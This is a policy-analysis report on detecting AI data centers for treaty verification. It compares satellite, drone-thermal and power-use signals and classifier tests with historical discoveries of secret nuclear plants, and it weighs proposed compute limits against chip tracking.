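SatVu had no working satellite for more than two years, until it launched HotSat-2 on March 30, 2026. *First light, real insight* (2026) presents the satellite's early images of two oil refineries and a gas plant. SatVu photographed one of the refineries, in Cuba, two days before the government announced that it had produced fuel from domestic crude. This gives some support to the idea that heat can reveal a restart early, but a refinery has much hotter equipment than a data center. SatVu plans a constellation with up to 20 passes a day, but with only one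 or two satellites in orbit, an inspector could not count on getting an image in the week that a site started.

### Heat images from drones

Drones have produced far more evidence about data centers than SatVu's satellites. SynMax began flying them over US sites in 2025 and planned to charge about $1,000 per flight. Drone images are sharper than satellite images, but a treaty party would normally need the host country's permission to fly.

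The clearest example is a four-section campus in Garland, Texas, which SynMax flew over on November 7, 2025. Two sections were already in service and looked warm. A third looked the same, although its announced opening was nearly eight weeks away, and the fourth was clearly colder. The two sections in service provided a comparison in the same image, under the same weather. At Abilene, SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* (2025) similarly found all the cooling units warm at the two operating buildings, while crews were still installing them at the next two.

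The warm units at Abilene show that equipment there was using electricity. SynMax treats them as proof that AI programs were running, but any computing would produce heat, and so would the load tests that engineers carry out before a site opens.

A hall may also be running without showing much heat. When SynMax flew over Fairwater on August 20, 2026, parts of the large fan array were warm, but the neighboring hall gave no strong heat signal, although Microsoft had reported it in operation. SynMax attributes this to the cooling units on the hall's sides, which are hard to see from above. The flight also took place around midday, when sun-warmed roofs and concrete reduced the contrast with the working equipment.

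Heat images are most useful at sites where construction changed little. The hall in Afton that opened earlier than SynMax's model predicted is in a former bitcoin mine, which already had buildings and a grid connection. According to SynMax's *Drone Imagery Confirms Helios 1 DC01 at Afton Is Operational* (2026), satellite images showed little movement there in May and June, and the hall already looked finished. Heat images from a flight on July 31 showed that its cooling units were hot. As at Colossus, reusing an existing site left less construction to see, and here the best evidence came after the computers had started.

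### The dispute over Vineland

At Vineland, the developer DataOne is building a campus for the computing company Nebius. The first hall has a planned capacity of 50 MW. Several groups tried to establish when it began running and reached different answers.

| Date | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Chillers for 25 MW in place | Half the hall running, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues |
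| January or February 2026 | Estimate from satellite tracking and company statements | All 50 MW complete, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| March 9, 2026 | SynMax drone flight | Cooling units cold, hall not running |
| June 3, 2026 | SynMax drone flight | Cooling units still cold |
| June 25, 2026 | SynMax drone flight | Some cooling units warm, 25 of 62 generators running |
| August 2026 | Floodlight drone flight | At least 45 of 62 generators running |

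Either SynMax missed a running hall twice, or Knuhtsen and colleagues counted an idle building as working because its chillers were in place. Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* (2026) found about 30 chillers in an image from April and also dates the start to early 2026, but it cites SemiAnalysis for the timing, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

Floodlight's *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'* reports that, according to maintenance logs, the first generators appear to have started in October. Neighbors had complained of noise since November. The site was therefore probably using power long before SynMax found any heat in June. That power could have been for computers, equipment tests or construction work.

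SynMax's *Still Cold* (2026) called the June 3 result "definitive", which was too strong. It argued that a 50 MW data center gives off 50 to 170 MW of heat, too much for a thermal camera to miss. The top of that range would require a PUE of 3.4. Epoch AI's default PUE of 1.4 for this site gives a total of 70 MW. A lightly loaded hall would have given off much less. Neither of SynMax's first two reports mentions the generator yard, which is about 500 meters from the halls.

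The June 25 flight, described in SynMax's *The Weekly Vulcan Report (Clone)* (2026), is more convincing because the cooling plant and the generators both showed signs of operating. Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom, independently found even more generators running in August. The site was therefore almost certainly operating by late June, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell whether it started then or several months earlier.

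The start of construction is uncertain too. Epoch AI dates the first clearing at Vineland to May 31, 2024, while SynMax dates the clearing for the first hall to February 22, 2025. The nine-month difference may be because they counted different parts of the property. Outside observers disagreed at least as much about when groundwork began here as about when operation began.

### Continuous power use

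A running data center uses power day and night, usually for years. At full load, a site with 100 MW of facility power would use 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. The utility's meter records are better evidence of this use than any image, but only for those with access to them. The records may also miss power generated on site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* finds that at least three of the seven US Stargate sites will use gas plants of their own. Satellites can detect the exhaust of such plants, as at Colossus 2, but exhaust is a much rougher measure of electricity use than a meter reading.

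### Signs that end and signs that stay

Clearing and deliveries end before a site opens, but substations and cooling units remain visible. The next table gives rough timing ranges for a large new campus, based on the sites in this and earlier sections. The length of a transformer's journey is an assumption, since it depends on the route.

| Sign | Start | Duration | Resolution needed | Who can see it |
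|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing and groundwork | 12 to 36 months before opening | Months | 10 m | Anyone with free satellite images |
| Steel frame | After the foundations | Weeks to months, until the roof and walls cover it | 50 cm for the steel, 10 m for the building's outline | Anyone for the outline, buyers of sharp images for the steel |
| Transformer journey | About 3 months before opening | About 3 days | 50 cm, on the right day | The maker, haulier, permit offices and bystanders |
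| Cooling unit deliveries | Usually 2 to 8 months before opening | Weeks | 50 cm, on the right days | The maker, haulier and people near the site |
| Substation | Often a year or more before opening, sometimes after it | Life of the site | 10 m for the yard, 50 cm for the equipment | The utility and buyers of sharp images |
| Installed cooling units | 2 to 8 months before opening | Life of the site | 50 cm for towers, 30 cm for chiller fans | Buyers of sharp images |
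| Heat from cooling | When equipment starts, including tests | As long as it runs | 3.5 m thermal from orbit, not yet independently tested | SatVu's customers, or drone operators with access |
| Power use | From the first connection | Life of the site | Not visible in images | The utility or the owner of a private power plant |

An analyst who sees a row of chillers a month before a site opens can still see it a year afterward, so the claim that a site is easier to detect during construction than in operation needs qualifying. Construction adds visible change to these lasting signs, and change draws attention to one patch of ground among thousands. Operation adds heat, exhaust and power use, which are better evidence of what the site is doing but are harder for an outsider to observe.

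A large AI data center is easier to detect in ordinary satellite images during construction than once it is running, but a utility can detect a running site at least as easily as one under construction.

### How repeated looks add up

A simple calculation shows why the duration of a sign matters so much. Let p be the probability that an observer detects the sign in one satellite pass, and n the number of passes while the sign is there. The probability of missing it every time is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, if the passes are independent. The probability of detecting it at least once is therefore:

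P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A satellite that passes over every five days would make about 90 passes during 15 months of groundwork, as at Galaxy. It would have a 60% chance of passing over during a three-day transformer journey, so the chance of detecting the journey is 0.6 × p, where p is the chance of detection in a single pass.

| Chance of detection per look (p) | 15 months of groundwork, 90 looks | Three-day transformer journey |
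|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 99% | 3% |
| 20% | over 99.9% | 12% |
| 100% | 100% | 60% |

Groundwork that an observer has only a 1% chance of noticing in each image is as likely to be found as a transformer in transit that an observer would always notice if a satellite passed overhead. In practice, the transformer would be even harder to detect, because a 70-foot transporter is only about two pixels long in a free satellite image. The chance of noticing it in a single image, p, would therefore be close to zero.

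The figures for groundwork are too optimistic because the looks are not independent. Cloudy days come in runs, and an analyst who mistakes a cleared field for a housing project one week will probably make the same mistake the next. If all the images from one month counted as one independent look, there would be 15 looks instead of 90, and at p = 5% the chance of detection would fall from 99% to 54%.

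Some sites may also have a feature that makes every look fail. Suppose 30% of sites lie in places that nobody examines, and the chance of detection per look is about 7% for the rest. The average chance per look across all sites is still about 5%, but the chance of detecting a site over 90 looks is only about 70%, and more looks would hardly raise it.

SynMax had a similar problem at a 40 MW data center near Glasgow, Scotland, where it first reported no clearing. After a fuller review of its archive, it found that crews had cleared the land in January 2026 and the first structures had appeared by June 24. The site covered much less ground than most projects of its capacity, so the early work fell below SynMax's detection threshold. Repeating the same check would not have helped, because the footprint was equally small in every image.

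There seems to be no published estimate of p for undeclared data centers. This probability is the product of the chance of a clear sky, the chance that a person or program examines that part of the image, and the chance of recognizing the site as suspicious. If these were 50%, 20% and 50%, p would be 5%. Only the first is easy to estimate from existing records. Automated search could greatly increase the second. The Glasgow case is little help in estimating the third, because SynMax already knew of the project and was looking for it.

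A lower p also delays detection. If the looks are independent and p = 5%, the average wait is 20 looks, or 100 days, which would leave about a year of the 15 months of groundwork. At p = 1%, the average wait would be 500 days, longer than the groundwork.

An observer can look at a finished site any number of times. If the observer bought four sharp images a year and had a 10% chance of recognizing the site in each, the chance of finding it within five years would be 88%, again assuming independent looks. On average, the computers would have been running for two and a half years when the site was found.

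## Secret nuclear construction and how it was found

Few hidden data centers have been found, so the best evidence on secret industrial construction comes from nuclear programs. A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium, which reactors produce, or highly enriched uranium. Enrichment plants make highly enriched uranium by raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. In the best-documented cases, outsiders often had pictures of the construction but usually learned its purpose from people or documents, sometimes years after the work began.

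| Site | Work began | First suspicion | Confirmation | Evidence that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, Soviet Urals | 1946 | 1940s, of an enrichment program | Aerial photographs, July 1959 | Informants for the program, power lines for the plant's size |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2006 or 2007 (disputed) | Several years before 2009 | Inspection, October 2009 | Design information from other governments |
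| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | 2001 | 2003 to 2005 | Spring 2007 | Photographs from inside the building |
| Three missile silo fields, China | Probably 2020 and 2021 | 2021 | 2021 | Inflatable covers over the silos |

### The Urals power grid in a magazine photograph

According to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, the Soviet Union began building its first plants for bomb material in 1946 and 1947, in closed cities that did not appear on maps. Western agencies got their first leads from people and freight papers. Lowenhaupt, a CIA analyst, describes in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* how they intercepted the letters of German scientists working in the Soviet Union and questioned defectors. The CIA also obtained a bill of lading for three freight cars of calcium that an East German factory had sent to a post-box address near Moscow. The purity requirements for the calcium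 pointed to atomic use, so the papers showed that someone at that address was making uranium metal. In 1952 and 1953 the CIA traced orders for several million square feet of fine nickel mesh a year, which an atomic program could only have needed for enrichment.

By 1958 the CIA knew of the plant at Verkh Neyvinsk but not how much it could produce. The plant used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push uranium gas through porous barriers many times, and the lighter uranium-235 gets through slightly faster. The output of such a plant is proportional to the electricity it uses, so the CIA wanted to know how much power the plant received.

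That August Charles Reeves, who had once controlled Boston's electricity network, showed Lowenhaupt a picture in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. It showed the control room of the Urals grid, with a diagram of power stations, lines and substations on the wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters. Lowenhaupt, in *The Decryption of a Picture*, explains how Reeves worked out what the diagram showed:

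1. One panel had the same pattern of line connections as a hydroelectric station in a Soviet trade journal. This gave Reeves a fixed point.
2. Soviet publications described the lines from that station to its neighbors, so he could name the next panels. He checked them against a British delegation's visit to two power stations, which had five and eight generators. The panels had the same numbers of dots.
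3. An anniversary book reported 102 miles of new line from a power station at Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk". Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad and arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk instead.
4. A camera balloon had photographed the route. The line bypassed the industrial city on the way, so the power station evidently served only the enrichment plant and another secret site.

In April 1959 Reeves estimated the plant's power supply at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%. A U-2 spy plane photographed the site in July, and analysts concluded that the estimate was about 10% too high. That error is smaller than the factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI expects from its cooling model. But the work took eight months and more than 140 sources, including press articles, prisoners' reports and local photographs. The plant was also already known and had been running for years, so the work did not detect its construction.

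Two other results show the limits of tracing power. By 1965 US analysts had reasonably accurate figures for the electricity going into the Soviet diffusion plants, but Bukharin reports that they remained very unsure of the output because they did not know how efficient the plants were. An analyst who knows how much power a data center uses but not which chips it has would face the same difficulty. In 1961 the US National Photographic Interpretation Center searched satellite images for new industries that would explain the large power supply in part of the Urals. Its report, *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR*, says the search "proved fruitless".

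### A tailor and a fur hat at Tomsk

Finding a second enrichment site, near Tomsk in Siberia, depended even more on informants. Lowenhaupt recalls in *Mission to Birch Woods* that it was hard to choose targets for the U-2 in 1957 because the best photographs covered a strip only five miles wide. A pilot had little chance of finding a plant unless someone already knew roughly where it was.

A German prisoner of war who had worked as a tailor near Tomsk supplied the plant's location. In 1949 he saw about 12,000 prisoners start work in a fenced area within eight days, and his supervisor told him it would be an atomic plant. The CIA also obtained a fur hat from a man who had lived in Tomsk. Laboratory analysis of the hat found traces of slightly enriched uranium, which pointed to an enrichment plant.

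The U-2 photographed the site on August 21, 1957, at the location the tailor had given. The complex covered about 40 square miles (100 km²) and had a 400 MW power plant. Four enrichment buildings and a reactor were already operating. The tailor had seen construction begin eight years before the photographs were taken.

### Fordow: a tunnel among hundreds

Fordow is an underground uranium enrichment plant about 20 km north of the Iranian city of Qom. It uses centrifuges, rapidly spinning cylinders that need far less electricity than gaseous diffusion. On September 21, 2009, Iran reported the plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009) records that the United States, Britain and France made it public four days later. The three countries' intelligence agencies had known of the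 site for several years, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Inspectors arrived on October 26. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) describes a plant at an advanced stage of construction, with space for about 3,000 centrifuges but none installed. A utilities building with transformers and water chillers was already standing. Iran planned to start operating the plant in 2011, so the IAEA had at least 15 months' warning.

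Satellite images show that the building work took place between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006 onward. Iran said that the tunnels were an emergency site in case of attack, and that its atomic energy organization had received them only in the second half of 2007. In *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date*, Brannan used commercial images to estimate that construction of the enrichment plant itself began between January 2006 and June 2007, earlier than Iran's date.

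The early images could not show what the tunnels were for. Brannan told IPS, in *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009), that the tunnels looked like many other military tunnels, of which Iran has hundreds. The IAEA also had extensive design information from several governments, which matched what its inspectors found. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility* reports, however, that Iranian officials had to change the number of centrifuges in each group to fit the space, and offered this as proof that the tunnels were originally built for something else.

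Analysts have the same problem today at Pickaxe Mountain, another underground complex in Iran. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) describes it as suitable for making centrifuge parts, assembling centrifuges or enriching uranium.

### Modified Code 3.1

Fordow had received no uranium when the IAEA inspected it, but the agency still found that Iran had failed to meet its obligations. Under a rule known as modified Code 3.1, undeclared construction is itself a breach.

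Under the original Code 3.1, from 1976, states had to report a new nuclear facility, normally at least 180 days before it was due to receive nuclear material. Acton (2009) explains in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* that this left inspectors too little time to prepare. The IAEA changed the rule in the early 1990s. A state now has to submit design information as soon as it decides to build or authorizes construction, and add detail as the design develops.

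Iran accepted the new version in February 2003, shortly after the discovery of its first secret enrichment plant, at Natanz. In March 2007 it announced a return to the old one, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the change. The IAEA replied that a state cannot alter or suspend these arrangements on its own. Acton adds that Iran's parliament had not ratified the original arrangements either, and that Iran regularly agreed to other changes without seeking parliament's approval. This seems a strong answer, since Iran's argument would also undermine the old rule it wanted to keep.

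Whether Iran reported Fordow late depends on which rule applied. The plant was due to receive uranium in January 2011, so the old rule would have allowed Iran to wait until July 2010, and its letter would have been early. Under the new rule, the letter was at least 20 months late, even if Iran decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007, as it said.

The new rule also makes a breach simpler to prove, because inspectors don't have to show that the plant has operated. They do have to show that someone decided to build a nuclear facility, which photographs can't show. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* says the decision could have come at any time before visible work. The IAEA therefore asked to see the original drawings and to meet the project manager and designers.

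Some proposals for AI treaties would also require notice of construction, and the timing of that notice would matter at least as much as it did at Fordow. Epoch AI allows 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, so a rule requiring notice 180 days before operation would require a report only about a month before the roof was complete. By then, free satellite images could have shown the groundwork for a year or more.

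A declaration is of limited use if inspectors can't visit the site. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that Iran again stopped applying modified Code 3.1 in February 2021. On June 12, 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location.

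### Al Kibar: a building without a visible purpose

Syria began building a reactor near the Euphrates River between April 26 and August 4, 2001, according to IAEA findings that the Jewish Policy Center summarizes. The U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) is the most detailed official account of how outsiders recognized it.

By 2003 US intelligence believed that contacts between Syrian officials and North Korean nuclear specialists probably concerned a nuclear project, but did not know where it was. In 2005 new information pointed to the Dayr az Zawr region in eastern Syria. Analysts searched satellite images and found a large unidentified building near a river. The only good older image showed the outside already complete. Outer walls and a false roof disguised the building's shape, and there was no visible cooling system,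 heavy ventilation or large electricity supply.

The United States recognized the building as a reactor in the spring of 2007, when it obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some of them inside the building. They showed the reactor vessel and the tubes for its control rods. Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts in the photographs to the building in the satellite images. By early August the cooling pipeline and pump house looked complete, and the reactor needed no further visible work before it could start. Israel bombed it on September 6, after almost six years of construction but only a few months of useful warning.

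US and Israeli contributions are hard to separate. *The Destruction of Al Kibar* (Oleson, 2019) reports that Israeli analysts had identified a Syrian nuclear program in a February 2004 report, but that the head of their agency was skeptical. According to KPBS (2008), US officials said they did not know of the facility until Israel sent its first intelligence, and an Israeli spy presumably took the photographs of the inside. The official briefing says that an American image search had found the building earlier. Both accounts could be true if the Americans had found the building without recognizing it as a reactor.

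Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, said in a speech reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008) that a foreign partner's report first identified the Al Kibar reactor, but that analysts would soon have recognized it anyway from the large cooling pipes that crews laid to the river that spring. Jeffrey Lewis, the arms control researcher who published the speech, is wary of accounts in which an agency praises its own work. Hayden's claim is plausible but impossible to test, because the analysts got the report and saw the pipes at about the same time. Even if Hayden is right, the pipes appeared so late that they would have given at most a few months of warning.

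Other experts took longer to accept the finding. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, notes that early skeptics included the head of the IAEA. Syria's demolition of the ruins added to the evidence by exposing heavy concrete structures in the same positions as the reactor parts in the photographs.

### Missile silos under inflatable domes

Private analysts found China's new missile silos without an informant. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes how Hans Kristensen, Korda's colleague at the Federation of American Scientists, used a short military video on Chinese state television to locate a training area of about 1,000 km². Crews there were building silos under inflatable domes like those used over tennis courts in winter. The domes protected the work from the weather and blocked the view from above.

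Once analysts knew what the domes looked like, they could search for more. Within a month in 2021, Korda and other researchers found three fields in northern China with room for 320 silos. The domes that hid each silo made the fields as a whole easy to recognize. US Strategic Command quickly confirmed the finds, which suggests that the US government already knew of them. Work had probably been under way for between a few months and a year and a half before the discovery, a much shorter time than at Al Kibar.

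The case is encouraging for satellite searches, but the analysts had unusually favorable conditions. They had a known example to work from, and the sites were nearly identical, very numerous and in open desert. A search for a single data center in an industrial zone would have none of these advantages.

### Dating the new hall at Natanz

Analysts can be very precise about a site they already watch. In 2020, after an explosion at Natanz, Iran began building an underground hall for assembling centrifuges. Defense One's *How AI Is Revealing the Secrets of Iran's Nascent Centrifuge Factory* describes how researchers at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation used software to count vehicles in 84 satellite images from May 2018 to May 2021.

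The researchers dated the start of construction to between August 30 and September 14, 2020. The number of vehicles rose ninefold over the next three months, then fell in the spring, by which time the roads had hardened surfaces. The researchers concluded that most of the excavation was finished and that centrifuge assembly might begin in 18 to 24 months.

Eighty-four images in three years is an average of one every 13 days, so a 15-day window is about as narrow as the images could support. Vehicle counts could help in the same way at a data center whose roof hides the interior. But the counts measure how busy the crews are, and the forecast for Natanz still depended on a guess about how much equipment Iran would install. As at Ajman, the researchers already knew where to look, since their images of Natanz begin more than two years before the work.

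### How closely a data center resembles a nuclear plant

The next table compares the nuclear sites with the data centers in earlier sections. Fordow's power figure assumes about 500 watts per centrifuge, including cooling and ventilation. Al Kibar's heat output is an approximate figure for the type of North Korean reactor it resembled.

| | Soviet diffusion plants | Fordow | Al Kibar | Large AI data centers |
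|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity supply | About 900 MW at Verkh Neyvinsk | Perhaps 1.5 MW | No power lines seen | 100 MW to over 1 GW |
| Heat to remove | Nearly all of the electricity | Nearly all of the electricity | About 25 MW | Nearly all of the electricity |
| Footprint | 100 km² for the whole Tomsk complex | Mostly inside a mountain | One main building, a pump house and pipes | 0.1 to 11 km² |
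| Time to build | Tomsk still growing after eight years | Three to five years, as planned | Six years | Usually one to three years, or months in a reused building |

A gigawatt data center is most like the Soviet uranium enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk in its power use. By 1965 US intelligence had found all the Soviet centers that produced plutonium or enriched uranium, despite the closed cities and censorship. This is fairly good evidence that a determined government can find industrial sites of that size. It is weaker evidence that a government could find small data centers, whose power use and size are closer to those of ordinary industrial sites.

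Cooling is also a reasonable parallel. If Hayden was right about the pipes, the cooling system for about 25 MW of heat was enough to reveal the reactor at Al Kibar, and a 100 MW data center must remove four times as much heat. Bukharin quotes a 1945 letter in which the scientific director of the Soviet atomic project expected steam from cooling towers to compromise the secrecy of the first plutonium plant. But Al Kibar's pipes were suspicious because the building had no ordinary reason to need so much water, whereas thousands of lawful buildings have rows of fans like those on a data center.

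The comparison is weakest on time, because it took between five and a half and six years to recognize the reactor at Al Kibar, longer than it takes to build any of the data centers in this survey. Better satellites partly make up for this. Korda writes that some companies can now photograph the whole globe every day at a resolution of 50 centimeters. Useful images of a particular site can still be scarce, as they were at Horinger.

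Nuclear plants also need more distinctive supplies than data centers do. The calcium and nickel mesh in the Soviet case had few other uses at that purity and in those quantities, whereas many kinds of customers buy transformers and chillers. AI chips would be a closer equivalent, but they arrive at the end of construction. A data center also leaves no physical trace like the uranium on the fur hat, so an inspector could not detect computing by sampling dust.

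### Informants, and the plants nobody found

People supplied crucial information about Tomsk and Al Kibar. They probably did so for Fordow too, but the governments that shared its design have not disclosed their sources. Large building projects employ many potential witnesses. More than 20,000 prisoners were working at one Soviet plutonium site in late 1947, and nearly 30,000 workers were building data centers near Galaxy in 2026.

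Witness reports can take years to arrive, however. The Soviet Union sent released prisoners to remote regions and made foreign specialists wait two years before going home. The CIA used the tailor's report eight years after the events it described, and a modern data center would have been running for years by then. A worker with a phone could pass on the same information in a day, but no treaty party can count on having such a witness.

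The larger problem is that this record leaves out plants nobody found. Suppose four secret projects came to light and four others did not. The true detection rate would be 50%, but the public record would look the same as if it were 100%. The delays in the table are biased too, since a project that has stayed secret for 20 years adds nothing to the average. The cases therefore cannot supply the chance of detection per look that the previous section's calculation requires.

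Soviet archives and memoirs partly fill this gap. A pilot centrifuge plant began operating at Verkh Neyvinsk in 1957, and a full industrial plant followed by 1964. That year US intelligence analysts judged significant production by centrifuges unlikely, partly because the Soviet diffusion plants were so large. They had measured the site's power and photographed its buildings, but they missed the change of technology inside. Bukharin adds that some Soviet factories for non-nuclear weapon parts, and research institutes in ordinary cities, also seem to have escaped notice. They lacked the distinctive features that exposed the larger plants.

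## Searching for a data center nobody has declared

Analysts knew roughly where to look for almost every data center described so far, because the owner had announced it or the press had reported it. Finding an undeclared site without such a tip is much harder, because an analyst searching a whole country has to pick out a few buildings from perhaps 100,000, rather than compare one known campus, such as Hyperion, with last month's picture of it. A computer program can probably recognize most large data centers from above, although most of the public evidence for this comes from one small test. Even a good program would flag many more ordinary buildings than undeclared data centers, so a search also needs other records, and usually an inspection to settle each case.

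### Doubts and hopes about satellite search

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research the computing behind AI, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because the number of chips, their type and their power use are hard to work out from above. The Federation of American Scientists, which summarizes their argument, agrees that the chips aren't visible but thinks that images can confirm how far construction has got and give a broad estimate of capacity. The cooling counts at Abilene and Horinger support the Federation's view when it comes to power. Heim and Pilz's doubts about chips are still reasonable, since Google buildings in Omaha with the same power can hold very different amounts of computing.

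The Federation is less hopeful about finding unknown sites. Data halls can look too generic, and smaller data centers may occupy part of an existing commercial building. The Federation calls automated detection "primarily conceptual", because a program would need many training images and would need to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* is more hopeful. Wasil and colleagues suggest that commercial satellites could detect specialized cooling units and the movement of computing equipment. They also suggest that machine learning could sort the images, as it already does in nuclear proliferation research. They consider infrared images particularly promising, but the mixed results from Vineland and Fairwater are a reason for caution.

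In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that a determined government could hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips, so they would not let a treaty depend on finding secret data centers. But they think a search might work if the agreement covered only sites with more than 50,000 chips.

Much of this disagreement is about the size of the site. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips need about 6 MW, so 50,000 would need about 60 MW. The Federation's study covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Both sources could therefore be right about the sites they cover.

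Epoch AI has found some sites in overhead images without a specific tip. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, its analysts came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. However, data centers cluster in this area, so an analyst would expect to find more of them there.

### Clymer's classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts images into categories, in this case data centers and everything else. In *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*, Buskirk (2016) trained support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, and chose their settings with an evolutionary algorithm.

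The most important result for treaties comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four small sites is a very small sample. A program that recognized half of all small data centers would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Detection could therefore start to fall anywhere between 3.2 MW and the size of the smallest site the program found, and 10 MW is a round number near that gap.

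Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites the sample contained, and the meaning of a perfect score depends on that number. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true detection rate could be as low as 74% if there were 10 sites, or 97% if there were 100. They also don't report how often the program mistook another building for a data center, which matters at least as much in a search.

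The test measured recognition of sites already known to be data centers, including the four that were missed, rather than the ability to find unknown ones. A country-wide search would also include places where data centers look different. *Coverage Biases in High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (2025) notes that some image collections over-represent America and Europe, which may make classifiers less accurate in developing regions. A program trained mostly on American sites might rely on outdoor substations to identify data centers, but in China and the Gulf the substation is often indoors. Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious fans outside, could be hard to recognize even in the United States.

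### Why small sites are hard to recognize

Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the drop near 10 MW to the type of cooling plant. Their figures assume about 1 MW per 1,000 H100-equivalents.

| Computing | Power | Usual cooling plant | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
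| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 m² of floor space. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000 m² building is unusual.

The argument is sound but has limits. Even at 3%, 30,000 of every million smaller buildings have a cooling tower, although few would have a whole row. Many AI sites have no towers. Abilene has air-cooled chillers and Fairwater has dry coolers, so a program would have to rely on the number and density of cooling units rather than their type.

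All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though they expect the larger ones to be difficult to conceal. By their ratio, the top of that range corresponds to 100 MW, the planned size of the data center at Ajman. They stress that the range is very uncertain and that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single public analysis. Such an analysis can show that sites of a given size are detectable, but not that smaller ones are undetectable. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

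The power needed for a given amount of computing also falls over time. Scher and Thiergart cite yearly increases of about 1.6 times in how much computing chips do per watt and about 3 times in how efficient training methods are. If both rates held, the power needed to train a system of a given ability would fall by a factor of 4.8 each year. Training that takes a 100 MW site today would take about 21 MW after one year and a little over 4 MW after two. Satellites can help enforce a limit now, but within two years the sites needed to exceed it might be below the range of Clymer's classifier.

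### Treaty limits far below the detectable size

Several proposed treaties would monitor much smaller amounts of computing than a satellite search could find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict AI training and dangerous AI research. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would license computing above one level and prohibit it above a higher one.

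The table gives the limits on processing speed that Koopmanschap and Barten list. It converts them into numbers of H100s using Epoch AI's figure of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second per chip, so the results are approximate.

| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing starts at | Prohibition starts at |
|---|---|---|
| Scher, Abecassis and colleagues | 16 H100s | no speed limit listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | about 50 H100s | about 5,000 H100s |
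| Aguirre | about 500 H100s | about 50,000 H100s |

Only Aguirre's prohibition is in the range where satellite detection seems to work. The monitoring limits are 20 to 600 times too low for satellite detection, so they would have to depend on tracking the chips.

Tracking new chips looks feasible because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip went to a monitored facility, inspectors would have to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began. Anyone building an undeclared data center could then fill it only with old or smuggled chips. Signs of construction would be a backup, most useful if chip tracking had failed or a party had moved existing chips to a new site.

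### What Epoch AI has located

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The world total is estimated from chip sales. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier figure of 15% of all leading AI chips. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but coverage has clearly grown a lot.

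Much of the other 54% is outside the scope of Epoch AI's work, so it is not necessarily hidden. The database gives priority to large sites and, with some exceptions, leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. Most of the entries are in the United States, although Epoch AI accepts smaller sites elsewhere to make the coverage more balanced. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing. Epoch AI usually starts from a public mention, so it can miss an unremarkable data center that nobody has written about, even if nobody tried to conceal it.

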